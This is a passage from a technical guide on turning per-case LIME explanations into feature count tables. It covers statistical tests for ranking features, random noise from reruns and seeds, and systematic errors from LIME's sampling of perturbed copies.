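On the diabetes model, the plain mean reached a rank correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.91 for the density-based rule, which takes the most common weight. The thesis's summary nevertheless presents 0.91 as the highest rank correlation. The density-based rule came first on the other two tables, and its average over all three is 0.70, against 0.68 for the plain mean. On a second measure, which compares the sizes of the scores with the sizes of the coefficients, the plain mean was closer to the coefficients on the diabetes and forest data.

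The homogeneity-weighted score did much worse than the others on the diabetes data. This is expected from its formula when there are two classes, because a feature that matters equally for predicting diabetes and for ruling it out loses most or all of its score. The method did well on the 20 newsgroups data, so its usefulness seems to depend heavily on the task.

Weighting the plain mean by R² brought its scores only about 1% closer to the coefficients, averaged over the three logistic regressions. The improvement was about 6% on the diabetes data, where R² varied most between cases, and below half a percent on the other two datasets. If all the explanations fit about equally well, weighting by R² multiplies them all by nearly the same number and changes almost nothing.

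Zokaitytė also replaced the columns with their averages, in order of importance, and recorded the model's error rate along the way. A higher average error rate means that the ranking put more influential columns first:

| Model | Random order | Mean absolute weight | Most common weight, with R² weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, logistic regression | 31.9% | 41.1% | 41.2% |
| Diabetes, XGBoost | 39.0% | 45.9% | 45.8% |
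| Credit, logistic regression | 31.8% | 30.3% | 30.4% |
| Credit, XGBoost | 33.9% | 45.1% | 43.7% |
| Forest, logistic regression | 51.6% | 47.7% | 52.5% |
| Forest, XGBoost | 34.2% | 44.8% | 44.6% |

Ranking features by mean absolute weight beat random order by a wide margin on four of the six models. The square-root rule gives the same ranking and therefore the same results, so its failure on text doesn't carry over to these tables.

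Random order did better than every rule on the credit regression, but this is weak evidence about the rules. The model was wrong on 33% of the test data, while always answering "low risk" would be wrong on only about 30%, so removing the model's most important columns can hardly make it worse. On the forest regression, random order beat every rule except the density-based one. The rankings there also had the lowest correlations with the coefficients, so LIME's weights may have been a poor guide to that model.

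The thesis didn't include occurrence counts either. Its results support reporting the plain mean alongside a count table for tabular data, and give little reason to prefer a more complicated rule.

### Counting features that occur together

Neither counts nor pooled weights record which features appear in the same explanations. Suppose two loan models each have 100 explained cases and k = 2. For the first model, half of the top-k lists contain income and debt, and the other half contain age and job. For the second, half contain income and age, and the other half contain debt and job. Every feature has a count of 50 for both models, but income and debt appear together in 50 explanations of the first model and in none of the second.

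An analyst who has saved the lists can count pairs as easily as single features. Larger sets are harder to count because there are so many. *CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) handles this with closed frequent itemsets, a technique from data mining. A set of features is frequent if it appears in at least a chosen share of the explanations, and closed if adding any other feature would reduce the number of explanations that contain it.

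In one example, six explanations contain these features: {b, c, e}, {a, b, d, e}, {a, b, d, e}, {a, b, c, e}, {a, b, c, d, e} and {b, c, d}. A set is frequent if it appears in at least half of them, which is three. The set {b, d, e} appears in three, but all three also contain a, so it is not closed, and listing {a, b, d, e} makes it redundant. There are 19 frequent sets but only seven closed ones, from which the analyst can recover all the others and their counts.

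CFIRE treats a feature as important in a case if it has more than 1% of the total absolute weight, so the lists can differ in length rather than having a fixed k. For each class, it finds the closed sets of features that appear in at least 1% of the explanations. It then looks up those features' values and turns them into rules, such as "petal length between 1 and 1.7 and petal width between 0.1 and 0.5" for one species of iris. Finally, it keeps a small selection of rules that together cover the cases in the class.

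Müller and colleagues tested the method on 14 datasets, with 50 neural networks for each, and checked whether the features in a rule were the ones that the explanation of a new case marked as important. With LIME, the average agreement was above 70% on only six datasets and fell to 31% on one. With SHAP, it was above 70% on all 14. The LIME-based rules still predicted the networks' outputs well on most datasets, including the one with 31% agreement, where their precision was 85%. A rule can therefore match a model's predictions while using features that LIME doesn't mark as important for those predictions. The tests used only 300 altered copies per case for LIME, far below the Python package's default of 5,000, so some of the disagreement may be noise in the explanations.

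## Random variation in the counts

Two analysts can explain the same model with the same settings and still get different count tables. They may draw different cases from the population, and LIME draws new randomly altered copies of each case every time it runs. Explainer noise is the variation from LIME's random draws.

### The precision of one count

Suppose a feature makes the top-k list in 30 of 50 randomly chosen cases. Its occurrence rate is 60%, but another 50 cases might give 54% or 68%. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, gives a range of plausible rates for the whole population. If $\hat r$ is the observed rate and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, the interval is

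$$\frac{\hat r+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For an observed rate of 60%, it narrows like this as the number of cases grows:

| Cases | Count | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 72% |
| 200 | 120 | 53% to 67% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 57% to 63% |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many cases. Estimating every rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 380 cases, and estimating it to within 3 points takes about 1,070. For features with a count of zero, the one-sided bound from the section on zero-count features is simpler.

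If the analyst has explained every case in the population, such as all of last year's loan applications, the counts have no random variation from sampling cases. The analyst still needs the interval to draw conclusions about next year's applications.

### Comparing two features

Suppose LIME explains 50 random cases for a loan model with five features, and k is 3. Suppose also that income appears in the top 3 for 48 cases, debt for 42, age for 37, job for 15 and region for 8.

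Debt is ahead of age by five. Checking whether their separate intervals overlap is a poor test of that lead, because both counts come from the same cases. Debt and age are both on the list in 34 cases and both off it in 5, and those 39 cases don't help to order them. Of the other 11, 8 list only debt and 3 list only age. If the two features were equally common in the population, each of the 11 cases would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3, in either direction, is

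$$p=2\sum_{m=0}^{3}\binom{11}{m}\frac{1}{2^{11}}=\frac{464}{2048}\approx 0.23.$$

This is the exact version of McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data. A p-value of 0.23 is weak evidence that debt is really ahead. The estimated difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly −3 to 23.

The two counts alone don't determine the p-value. Counts of 42 and 37 could come from a split of 5 to 0, which gives a p-value of 0.06, or from a split of 13 to 8, which gives 0.38. A reader of a published count table therefore needs the underlying lists to run the test.

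At k = 1, two features can't both appear in the top k for the same case, so the test uses every case in which either one ranks first. In the ten-case example from earlier sections, A ranks first in six cases and D in four. The p-value is 0.75, so ten cases are far too few to rank one feature above the other.

If the true shares for the loan model matched those in the sample (16% of cases with only debt and 6% with only age), the analyst would need about 170 cases for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05. It is best to fix that number in advance, because standard tests produce too many false positives when the analyst keeps adding data until the result is significant, as Goldwasser and Hooker note in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*.

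### An interval for each feature's rank

A table with 16 features has 120 pairs. If all 16 were equally common, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce up to six "significant" differences on average. Testing only the most striking pair has the same problem, because choosing it in effect means comparing all 120.

Holm's method corrects for testing many pairs at once. The analyst sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of pairs, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is too large. With 120 pairs, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.0004 for any difference to count as significant. That requires at least 13 cases in which only one of the two features is in the top k, even if it is the same feature every time.

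Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, turn these pairwise results into an interval for each feature's rank. With rank 1 as the highest,

- the best plausible rank is 1 plus the number of features that are significantly ahead of it;
- the worst plausible rank is the total number of features minus the number that it is significantly ahead of.

They use a paired t-test, but the method works with any valid paired test, including the exact one above. These are the ten pairs in the loan example:

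| Pair | Cases with only the first / only the second | p |
|---|---|---|
| income, debt | 8 / 2 | 0.11 |
| income, age | 13 / 2 | 0.007 |
| debt, age | 8 / 3 | 0.23 |
| age, job | 33 / 11 | 0.001 |
| job, region | 10 / 3 | 0.09 |
| the other five pairs | | below 0.0001 |

Seven pairs of features differ significantly under Holm's method. The eighth-smallest p-value, 0.09 for job and region, is above its limit of 0.05/3. The resulting rank intervals are 1 to 2 for income, 1 to 3 for debt, 2 to 3 for age, and 4 to 5 for job and region.

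If the tests are valid, the probability that all five intervals contain the true ranks is at least 95%. Based on these intervals, income, debt and age could each be among the two most frequent features, so an analyst who wants to be confident of including the true top two has to name all three.

Neuhof and Benjamini show that a ranking from 50 cases can be unstable. They ranked the features of a bike-rental model by average absolute SHAP value, using 1,000 samples of 50 cases each. One order appeared in 69.4% of the samples, and another, with the month and the working-day indicator swapped, appeared in 29.1%. An analyst with only one of those samples would have seen a single ranking and not this variation.

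In simulations with a target coverage of 90%, the method's intervals were wider than necessary and contained all the true ranks almost 100% of the time. Features that the model doesn't use also widen the intervals. In a model with 118 features, 31 had an importance of exactly zero, and the interval for each of those covered all 31 of the lowest ranks. In a count table, the interval for each feature with a count of zero will likewise cover all the ranks those features share, because no case can separate them.

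### How much a rerun changes a count

Now keep the cases fixed and run LIME again with new seeds. Let $p_{ij}$ be the chance that feature $j$ enters the top-k list of case $i$. If the runs for different cases are independent, the variance of the count across reruns is

$$\operatorname{Var}(C_j)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_{ij}(1-p_{ij}).$$

A feature with $p_{ij}=0.5$ in all 50 cases has an expected count of 25 and a standard deviation of 3.5. A feature that is certain to make the list in 25 cases and certain to miss it in the other 25 has the same expected count, but its standard deviation is 0. If every $p_{ij}$ is 0.95, the standard deviation is 1.5.

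The Wilson interval already includes this noise if LIME ran once per case with independent seeds. Suppose $p$ varies over the population of cases, with mean $r$ and variance $V$. With $R$ runs per case, the variance of the estimated rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{R}\right).$$

When $R=1$, this equals $r(1-r)/n$, the usual variance of a proportion. More runs per case shrink only the second term.

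For example, a feature might always appear in the top k for 40% of cases, never appear for another 40%, and have a 50% chance of appearing in each run for the remaining 20%. With 50 cases and one run each, the standard error of its rate is 7.1 percentage points. Ten runs per case lower that only to 6.4, but using the same 500 runs on 500 different cases lowers it to 2.2. For a fixed number of runs, new cases always give a more precise rate than reruns, unless $p$ is the same in every case. Reruns are still useful for measuring the noise, and for reducing it when there are no more cases to explain.

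### Why features near the cut-off vary most

The product $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p=0.5$, where a feature is as likely to be on the list as off it. That happens when its weight is close to the weights around rank k. Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, give a bound for two features with independent scores. If their average scores are $\mu_1>\mu_2$ and their variances across reruns are $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, the chance that a run fails to put the first ahead is at most

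$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}.$$

The bound is loose because it holds for any distribution. If the error in each weight is normal with a standard deviation of 0.005, features with average weights of 0.15 and 0.10 practically never swap order. Features whose average weights differ by 0.01 swap in about 8% of runs, and those whose average weights differ by 0.002 swap in about 39%.

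How much a count varies therefore depends on where the top-k cutoff falls among the weights. In the earlier example with 20 features and k = 10, the 17 unused features had weights near zero, and each appeared in the top 10 about 41% of the time. Over 50 cases, rerunning LIME would by itself give each of their counts a standard deviation of about 3.5.

A smaller k is not always more stable, though. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran LIME 50 times on each of 50 cases from four datasets and checked whether the top k features were clearly separated from the rest. For a random forest that predicts which customers will leave a company, the top four features were clearly separated in about 30% of cases and the top six in about 60%. This may be because the fourth, fifth and sixth features often have similar weights, so a cutoff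 at four splits them.

Their criterion is strict enough that a case can fail even though its top-k list is the same in most runs. For every pair of one feature inside the list and one outside, they required the distributions of the two weights to be at least 0.9 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. For normal distributions with equal spread, a distance of 0.9 means the two features swap order in about 3% of runs.

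### Seeds

The formula for the count's variance assumes independent runs, but a common way of setting seeds breaks that assumption. In LIME's source code, the explainer creates its random-number generator once, when the user builds it. Each case therefore gets new random numbers if the user keeps the same explainer, but rebuilding it with `random_state=42` for every case restarts the generator from the same point. Under the default bins, the draws don't depend on the case, so every case then gets the same 5,000 copies, except for the first copy, which is the case itself.

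If those copies happen to exaggerate the effect of a high income, they do so for every high-income applicant, so the errors add up instead of averaging out. With 50 cases at $p=0.5$ and an average correlation of 0.1 between cases, the count's standard deviation is 8.6, compared with 3.5 for independent cases. If the cases are all alike, the feature is on every list or on none, and the standard deviation is 25.

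The repeated seed also makes the problem hard to notice, because rerunning the script gives exactly the same table. Parallel processing can cause the same fault if each worker starts with a copy of the same explainer. A seed that depends on both the case number and the run number prevents this. According to its documentation, LIME has no fixed seed by default, so it draws from NumPy's shared generator. This gives new numbers for each case but makes the table hard to reproduce.

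Sharing a seed is useful when an analyst compares two models on the same case. Both models then get the same perturbed copies, which removes some of the noise from the comparison.

### A procedure for measuring both sources

The following procedure runs LIME several times per case, so it can measure explainer noise as well as the variation between cases:

```
choose n random cases, k, and R seeds per case (for example, R = 5)

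for each case i:
    for each run s from 1 to R:
        explain case i with a seed unique to (i, s), selection off
        record which features are in the top k
    a[i][j] = share of the R lists that contain feature j

rate[j] = average of a[i][j] over the cases

repeat 2,000 times:
    draw n cases with replacement, keeping each case's row a[i] whole
    recompute every rate
interval for rate[j] = the middle 95% of the recomputed values

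test all pairs of columns of a, apply Holm's method,
and derive an interval for each feature's rank
```

Bootstrapping draws cases with replacement and recalculates the counts. It must resample whole cases, because repeated runs on the same case are not independent. Suppose a feature is always in the top k for half of the cases and never for the rest. Treating 50 cases with five runs each as 250 independent results gives a standard error of 3.2 percentage points instead of the correct 7.1. If cases are grouped, such as several visits by the same patient, the bootstrap should resample whole groups.

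The averages $a_{ij}$ can be fractions, so the coin-toss test no longer applies. A paired t-test on the differences $a_{ij}-a_{il}$ can replace it when there are enough cases. Neuhof and Benjamini found that rank intervals read directly off the bootstrap don't reliably contain the true ranks. The bootstrap also fails for a feature that appears in none of the lists, because every resample gives zero.

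The shares also give an estimate of the noise. For one case, the sample variance of a feature's membership is

$$s_{ij}^2=\frac{R}{R-1}\,a_{ij}(1-a_{ij}).$$

Adding this over the cases estimates the variance of a single-run count, and dividing the sum by $R$ gives the variance that remains after averaging. *Utilizing stability criteria in choosing feature selection methods yields reproducible results* (2020) uses the same variance in a measure by Nogueira that corrects for chance. For top-k lists from $d$ features, the measure for one case is

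$$1-\frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_{ij}^2}{\frac{k}{d}\left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)}.$$

The measure is 1 if all the lists are identical and averages 0 for random lists. Suppose five runs on a case with 16 features and k = 3 all include income and debt, while age fills the remaining place three times and job twice. The measure is then 0.75. For lists of equal length, it equals the overlap beyond chance described in the section on choosing k.

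The analyst can instead average the weights over the runs and then make one list per case. In the same example, age would then get the whole point if its average weight were slightly higher than job's, whereas averaging the lists gives age 0.6 and job 0.4. Averaging weights comes closer to the list that LIME would produce with unlimited copies. Averaging lists divides the point between nearly tied features, and the total is still nk. The analyst should state which method the table uses.

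### What reruns have found

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on a random forest's prediction for one case from a breast-cancer dataset, asking for the top five features each time. Only three features appeared in every list, and their order varied. However, they used 1,000 perturbed copies per run and selected features with the lasso. LIME's default of 5,000 copies would reduce the random error in the weights by a little over half.

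Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) found in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* that the amount of noise depends on the model and the case. For one newsgroup post, the words "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" were the top three in all 100 runs. On artificial data with eight features, the top three varied between runs. They also explained two cases 50 times each for a random forest trained to imitate COMPAS, a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and saw little change in the top five.

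LIME's explanations also vary more between runs when it uses fewer copies. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, got three noticeably different explanations of one dog photo from three runs with 100 copies each. The running time grows in proportion to the number of copies, but the error falls only with the square root of that number, so halving the error takes about four times as long.

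Larger tests have found fairly good agreement between runs. In *Inpainting Insights* (2026), ten LIME runs on each of 100 images had an average Kendall's W of 0.889, where 0 means no agreement between rankings and 1 means complete agreement. The calculation covered only the ten patches with the largest average weights, so it doesn't directly measure how often a patch enters or leaves the list. *ITL-LIME* (2025) compared which features LIME selected and reports an average Jaccard overlap (shared features divided by all features in either list) of 0.79 in one setting and 0.87 in another. If the lists were the same length, roughly nine in ten features matched.

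The most careful measurement for tabular data is in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. Patel used LIME to explain a random forest's predictions of whether people in a US census dataset earn more than $50,000. The study covered 120 people, with five LIME runs per person and 5,000 copies per run. Patel used the reruns to measure how much a new seed alone changes an explanation, as a noise floor to compare with the effect of grouping ages into ranges.

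Grouping ages changed LIME's weight for age by more than the noise floor in only two of six conditions, both with three age ranges. With three ranges of equal width, the median change was 0.0073, about three times the floor of 0.0023. With five ranges that each held about a fifth of the training data, the change was indistinguishable from the floor, and in the other three conditions it was below the floor. These comparisons used the same seed before and after grouping, so a change below the floor can still be real, but someone comparing two ordinary LIME runs couldn't tell it from noise.

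The rankings barely changed between two seeds, with a median rank correlation of 0.944 over all 12 features and a median top-3 overlap of 1.00. This is encouraging for counts at k = 3, but the median overlap could be 1.00 even if nearly half of the comparisons had different lists. The average overlap would be more informative for a count table, since every changed list moves a point from one feature to another. Patel turned off LIME's default binning for these runs, so the figures may not carry over to the default settings.

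### Testing whether one top-k list is stable

Goldwasser and Hooker offer tests for whether the top-k list of a single explanation is correct, in the sense that more copies wouldn't change it. One test covers only which features are in the list, and another also covers their order. When a feature's closest rival outside the list is the hardest to rule out, the test for membership reduces to a comparison of the two:

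$$\frac{|\beta_1|-|\beta_2|}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}>z_{1-\alpha/2},$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard errors of the two weights, which the analyst can estimate from reruns, and $\alpha$ is the accepted error rate. The features in the list all have to pass.

With standard errors of 0.005 and $\alpha=0.05$, weights of 0.15 and 0.10 differ significantly, since the test statistic is 7.1 and the threshold is 1.96. A gap of 0.01 gives a statistic of only 1.4, which is not significant. If that gap stayed the same, increasing the number of copies from 5,000 to about 9,600 would make it significant. A gap of 0.002 would require about 240,000 copies, so trying to determine the order of nearly tied features is rarely worthwhile.

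S-LIME automates a similar calculation. As the lasso adds features one at a time, the algorithm tests whether the best candidate would probably still beat the runner-up on a new set of copies. If not, it estimates how many copies would be enough and starts again. Two equally important features would keep it running forever, so Zhou and colleagues set an upper limit on the number of copies.

Goldwasser and Hooker tested a stricter version of S-LIME on neural networks for five datasets, with 30 cases per dataset and 50 runs per case. They treated the most common order as correct and measured how often the verified top features differed from it. With a permitted error rate of 10%, the highest error rate for the top two features was 6%. For the top five, the procedure made no errors on three of the datasets. On the other two, it couldn't verify the order for all of the cases, partly because its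 correction for multiple tests is conservative.

A count table should report the share of cases whose top-k membership passes the test. Cases that fail should stay in the table, because dropping them would leave only cases with a clear gap in weight after the kth feature, and the model may depend on different features in those cases. A high share rules out explainer noise as a major problem, but LIME's weights can still have systematic errors, which more copies or seeds can't remove.

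## Systematic errors that counting does not remove

Suppose a count table shows income in 80% of the top-3 lists. A reader could take that to mean any of these:

| Claim | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| LIME puts income in the top 3 for 80% of the cases under these settings | The counting is correct |
| Income is one of the three strongest influences on the prediction in 80% of the cases | LIME's weights put the features in the right order for each case |
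| The model relies heavily on income overall | Strong influences on single predictions add up to reliance across the whole population |

The table by itself supports only the claim about LIME's output. Separate tests, covered in the section on checking the ranking against the model, are needed to tell whether the model relies on income overall. The claim about what influences single predictions depends on whether LIME's weights are right.

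Counting over many cases helps when the errors in the weights are random, like seed noise, because they put a feature on some lists and take it off others. It doesn't help with an error that LIME repeats in every case. Suppose income is among the three strongest influences in only 40% of cases, but LIME lists it in 80%. The 95% interval for the occurrence rate is 67% to 89% with 50 cases and 79% to 81% with 5,000, so the larger sample makes the estimate more precise but leaves it about 40 percentage points too high.

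### Copies that don't resemble real data

LIME changes each feature separately, so its altered copies can combine values that never occur together. Suppose a dataset of homes has columns for floor area and number of rooms, and every real home is in the same quartile for both. LIME draws the two quartiles independently, so they match in only a quarter of the copies. The rest include homes with ten rooms and a floor area of 30 square metres. If every real home is also in the same quartile for a third column, all three match in one copy out of 16.

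The model had no training examples like these, so its outputs for them can be almost anything, and they still affect the weights. Take a loan model that uses income and credit limit. Real customers are either low on both or high on both, but LIME also creates the two mixed combinations:

| Income | Credit limit | Real customers? | Approval probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | yes | 0.2 |
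| high | high | yes | 0.6 |
| high | low | no | 0.2 |
| low | high | no | 0.9 |

If all copies count equally, a high credit limit gets a weight of 0.55 and a high income gets −0.15. If the model's output in the last row were 0.6 instead of 0.9, the weights would be 0.40 and 0. No real customer's prediction would change, but income would lose a weight that might have put it in the top k. The same error occurs for every customer, because low-income customers get the same weights with the signs reversed.

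How often independent noise produces unrealistic records depends on how strongly the features are correlated. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) added random noise to two measurements in copies of breast-cancer records, and flagged a copy as anomalous if it was farther from real records than about 90% of real records are from each other. For radius and perimeter, which have a correlation of 0.998, 66% of the copies were anomalous with independent noise and 12% with noise that preserved the correlation. For radius and texture, which have a correlation of 0.31, about 7% were anomalous with either method.

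Noise that preserves correlations can still produce impossible values. In a test on five numeric columns of US census data, about 73% of the copies broke a physical constraint with either kind of noise. Most of these copies had negative capital gains or losses. Both columns are often zero, and symmetric noise pushes a zero below zero half the time.

### A neighbourhood that covers most of the data

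LIME's default kernel gives even the most distant copies 41% of the weight it gives the case itself, and there are very few close copies to outweigh them. With 16 numeric columns, an average copy falls in the same bin as the case on only four. Of 5,000 copies, about 135 match the case on at least half of the columns, and on average fewer than one, excluding the case itself, matches on 12 or more. The surrogate therefore mostly describes the model's average behaviour over the whole dataset.

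Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, show what can go wrong with a model that switches between two formulas:

$$f(X)=\begin{cases}X_1+X_2 & \text{if } X_6\le 0\\ X_3+X_4 & \text{if } X_6>0\end{cases}$$

For a case with a negative $X_6$, changing $X_3$ or $X_4$ does not change the prediction. But $X_6$ is positive in about half of LIME's copies, where $X_3$ and $X_4$ do affect it. LIME averages over both halves, so it gives all four features similar slopes. The default kernel only increases the share of weight on copies that follow the case's own formula from 50% to about 52%. Which two features rank highest then depends mostly on which have extreme values, because a feature's weight is three times larger in the outer bins than in the inner ones.

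Amoukou and Brunel tested LIME on this model and two more complicated ones. For each case, they counted how many of the active formula's features appeared in a top-k list of the same length, excluding the features that control the switch. They compared LIME with LOCO, which measures how much worse predictions get without a feature and gives every case the same ranking. They also tested their own method, R-LOCO, which applies LOCO separately to groups of similar cases.

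| Model | LIME | LOCO | R-LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 53% | 50% | 97% |
| Sums with curved terms | 43% | 50% | 86% |
| Products of two features | 44% | 50% | 67% |

LIME's separate lists for each case were about as accurate as a single list for all cases. The features were independent, so unrealistic combinations of feature values can't explain this. The exact percentages may not carry over to other models, because the models tested switch formulas more abruptly than most and suit a method that divides cases into groups.

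Errors in individual lists don't always distort the count table. In the first model, each of the four features matters in half of the cases and LIME lists each in about half, so the counts come out right even though many of the lists are wrong. But suppose the switch is uneven, with $X_1+X_2$ applying to 900 of 1,000 cases and $X_3+X_4$ to the other 100. In LIME's copies, $X_3$ and $X_4$ now matter only about a tenth of the time, so their weights are too small to reach the top 2 in any case:

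| Feature | Cases where it matters | LIME count (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 900 | 1,000 |
| $X_2$ | 900 | 1,000 |
| $X_3$ | 100 | 0 |
| $X_4$ | 100 | 0 |

More cases wouldn't help, because LIME gives the wrong list for every member of the smaller group.

A weight can also come entirely from a distant part of the data. Suppose a model with two columns outputs 1 when both are in their third bin and 0 otherwise. For one case, the first column is in its third bin and the second in its first bin. Changing only the first column never affects this prediction, whereas moving the second to its third bin raises it from 0 to 1. But Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for such models gives the first column a weight of 0.22 and the second −0.11, so LIME ranks them in the wrong order. They expect these errors to be less visible with many columns, because a case is then less likely to line up with a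 distant region.

LIME's R² doesn't reliably reveal the problem, because distant copies dominate it too. Burger fitted simple logistic surrogates to a two-input neural network at 50 points near its decision boundary. The average squared error was 0.109 close to the points but 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood, because only 4% of the test copies were close. LIME uses a different surrogate, but any average over mostly distant copies can hide a poor fit nearby.

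Narrowing the kernel helps only a little. With 16 columns, halving the width cuts the closeness weight of the farthest copies from 41% to 3%, but so few copies are close to the case that the weighted average number of matching columns rises only from 4.2 to 4.7. An analyst can get closer copies by setting `discretize_continuous=False`, which turns off the bins, and `sample_around_instance=True`, which centres the sampled numeric values on the case.

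The width can still change individual weights. When Amoukou and Brunel halved it for a random forest trained on German credit data, 20% of the weights changed sign. Some of those may have been so close to zero that a new seed would also have flipped their signs.

### How much the choice of copies changes the top feature

Burger also compared six ways of making the copies for 250 people, using a random forest and six columns of the census data: age, working hours, type of employer, marital status, occupation and family relationship. For each person, the reference method drew 1,500 copies from the 150 most similar people in the training data, keeping each row whole. Other versions shuffled some or all of the columns among those copies, which breaks the links between features but keeps the same values. The last used LIME's own copies. All six fitted the surrogate with LIME's procedure, with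 the default bins turned off.

| Copies | Top feature differs from the reference | Anomalous copies | Squared error on similar real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rows (reference) | – | 4.2% | 0.0064 |
| Whole rows, drawn again | 8.0% | 4.2% | 0.0064 |
| Numeric columns shuffled | 16.4% | 4.4% | 0.0064 |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 17.6% | 4.8% | 0.0066 |
| All columns shuffled | 20.4% | 4.8% | 0.0066 |
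| LIME's own | 90.0% | 35.9% | 0.0172 |

Redrawing the reference copies changed the top feature for 8% of people, so random sampling alone causes about that much disagreement. Using LIME's own copies instead changed it for 90%. Two methods that each picked one of the six features at random would disagree 83% of the time, so LIME and the reference agreed no more often than chance.

Burger cautions that this comparison doesn't isolate one cause. LIME's copies differ from the reference in how widely they spread, which people they represent, and how the features relate to each other. Shuffling all the columns had a much smaller effect, so disrupted relationships between features among similar people can't account for most of the 90%, and the wider neighbourhood probably matters more.

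The experiment also measures how sensitive the top feature is, but doesn't show which method gets it right. The 150 most similar people probably share most of a person's categories. If nearly all of them are married, the reference surrogate has little data on the effect of marital status. Marital status varies much more among LIME's copies, so they may reveal a real effect that the reference misses. But LIME's surrogate predicted the model's output for similar real people less accurately, which counts against reading its weights as local influences.

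A good fit doesn't determine the ranking either. The surrogates from shuffled copies fitted about as well as the reference, but their top feature differed for up to a fifth of the people. Burger didn't build count tables, and some of these differences could cancel out across cases.

### Features that matter only together

As the section on zero-count features explained, LIME can miss two features that matter only together, for example when a model adds 0.3 to its output if exactly one of them is high. Whether LIME misses them depends on how common each value is. Suppose both are yes-or-no features, and the second is "yes" in a share $q$ of the copies. If the copies count equally, the weight for a "yes" on the first feature is

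$$0.3(1-q)-0.3q=0.3(1-2q).$$

If "yes" and "no" are equally common for both features, both weights are zero, and counting pairs of features doesn't reveal them either.

If only 10% of the copies have a "yes" for the second feature, the first feature's weight is 0.24. The model treats the two features exactly as before, but LIME now detects the first one easily. A feature's count can therefore depend on how common another feature's values are in the training data.

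A more flexible surrogate can represent joint effects. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, replace the linear model with a decision tree and then adjust its splits by gradient descent. They report that it consistently fits better than LIME's usual surrogates on several tabular datasets. But a tree that adds one split at a time can also struggle with the example above, because splitting on either feature alone doesn't reduce the error. Analysts using a tree also need a new rule for ranking features, since a tree has no single weight per feature.

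### Effects hidden inside a bin

The default bins can hide a large effect if the effect averages out within each bin. Suppose a model predicts daily bike rentals from the day of the year, among other features, and predicts 500 more rentals at weekends. Each quartile bin covers about 91 days, or 13 weeks, so every bin has the same share of weekends. The average output is then the same in all four bins, so the day of the year gets a weight near zero for every case.

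A threshold inside a bin causes a different error. Suppose a model adds 0.4 to a patient's risk above the age of 70, the top age bin starts at 55, and 40% of the copies in that bin are over 70. LIME gives age a weight of 0.16 for everyone in the bin. That is too small for an 80-year-old, since age adds 0.4 to their risk, and misleading for a 56-year-old, whose risk would be the same at any younger age. If 0.16 is large enough to put age in the top k for both patients, each explanation adds one to age's count.

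Smaller bins reduce this error. LIME's `discretizer` argument also offers deciles and entropy-based bins. Deciles put fewer copies in the case's bin, which increases the random error in each weight by about 44%. They would still miss the weekend effect, because each decile would cover about five weeks. Turning the bins off wouldn't help either, because a straight line can't fit a pattern that rises and falls every week.

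### Near-duplicate columns

Two columns that measure nearly the same thing can split the weight of one effect, leaving both out of the top k. Suppose income has a weight of 0.40, debt 0.30 and age 0.25, so income should rank first. But the dataset has both annual and monthly income, and the model uses them equally. For a linear model, Garreau and von Luxburg's results imply that each column's weight is proportional to its own coefficient, so the two income columns get 0.20 each. With k = 2, every list contains debt and age, and both income columns have a count of zero.

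At k = 4 the problem reverses. Both income columns are on every list, and one of them takes a place that another feature could have had.

Duplicates can also look more important than they are. A linear model might assign effects of +1.0 and −0.9 to two nearly identical columns. In real data the columns move together, so their combined effect is only 0.1. But LIME changes them separately, so both end up near the top of the list.

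The analyst can add the signed weights of near-duplicate columns before ranking, which gives 0.40 for income in the first example and 0.1 for the pair in the last one. This works when the model adds up the columns' effects. Otherwise it is safer to change the columns together when making the copies, and to rank the columns as one feature. Either way, the analyst should decide which columns belong together before looking at the counts.

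### Sampling that keeps related features together

Several variants of LIME are meant to make the copies more realistic. Some draw them from real rows near the case, and others generate them with a neural network trained on the data. *CoLIME with 2D Copulas for Reliable Local Explanations on Imbalanced Network Data* (Bacevicius, Sutiene and colleagues, 2025) uses copulas, functions that describe the dependence between columns separately from each column's own distribution. CoLIME finds pairs of strongly related columns, fits a copula to each pair, and draws both values together.

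They tested it on models that detect attacks in network traffic. For the most strongly related pairs, the average R² was 22% to 60% higher than with ordinary LIME, and the overlap between the features chosen in repeated runs was 2% to 5% higher:

| Dataset and model | R²: LIME | R²: CoLIME | Overlap: LIME | Overlap: CoLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017/2018, random forest | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
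| CIC-IDS2017/2018, XGBoost | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| UNSW-NB15, random forest | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| UNSW-NB15, XGBoost | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

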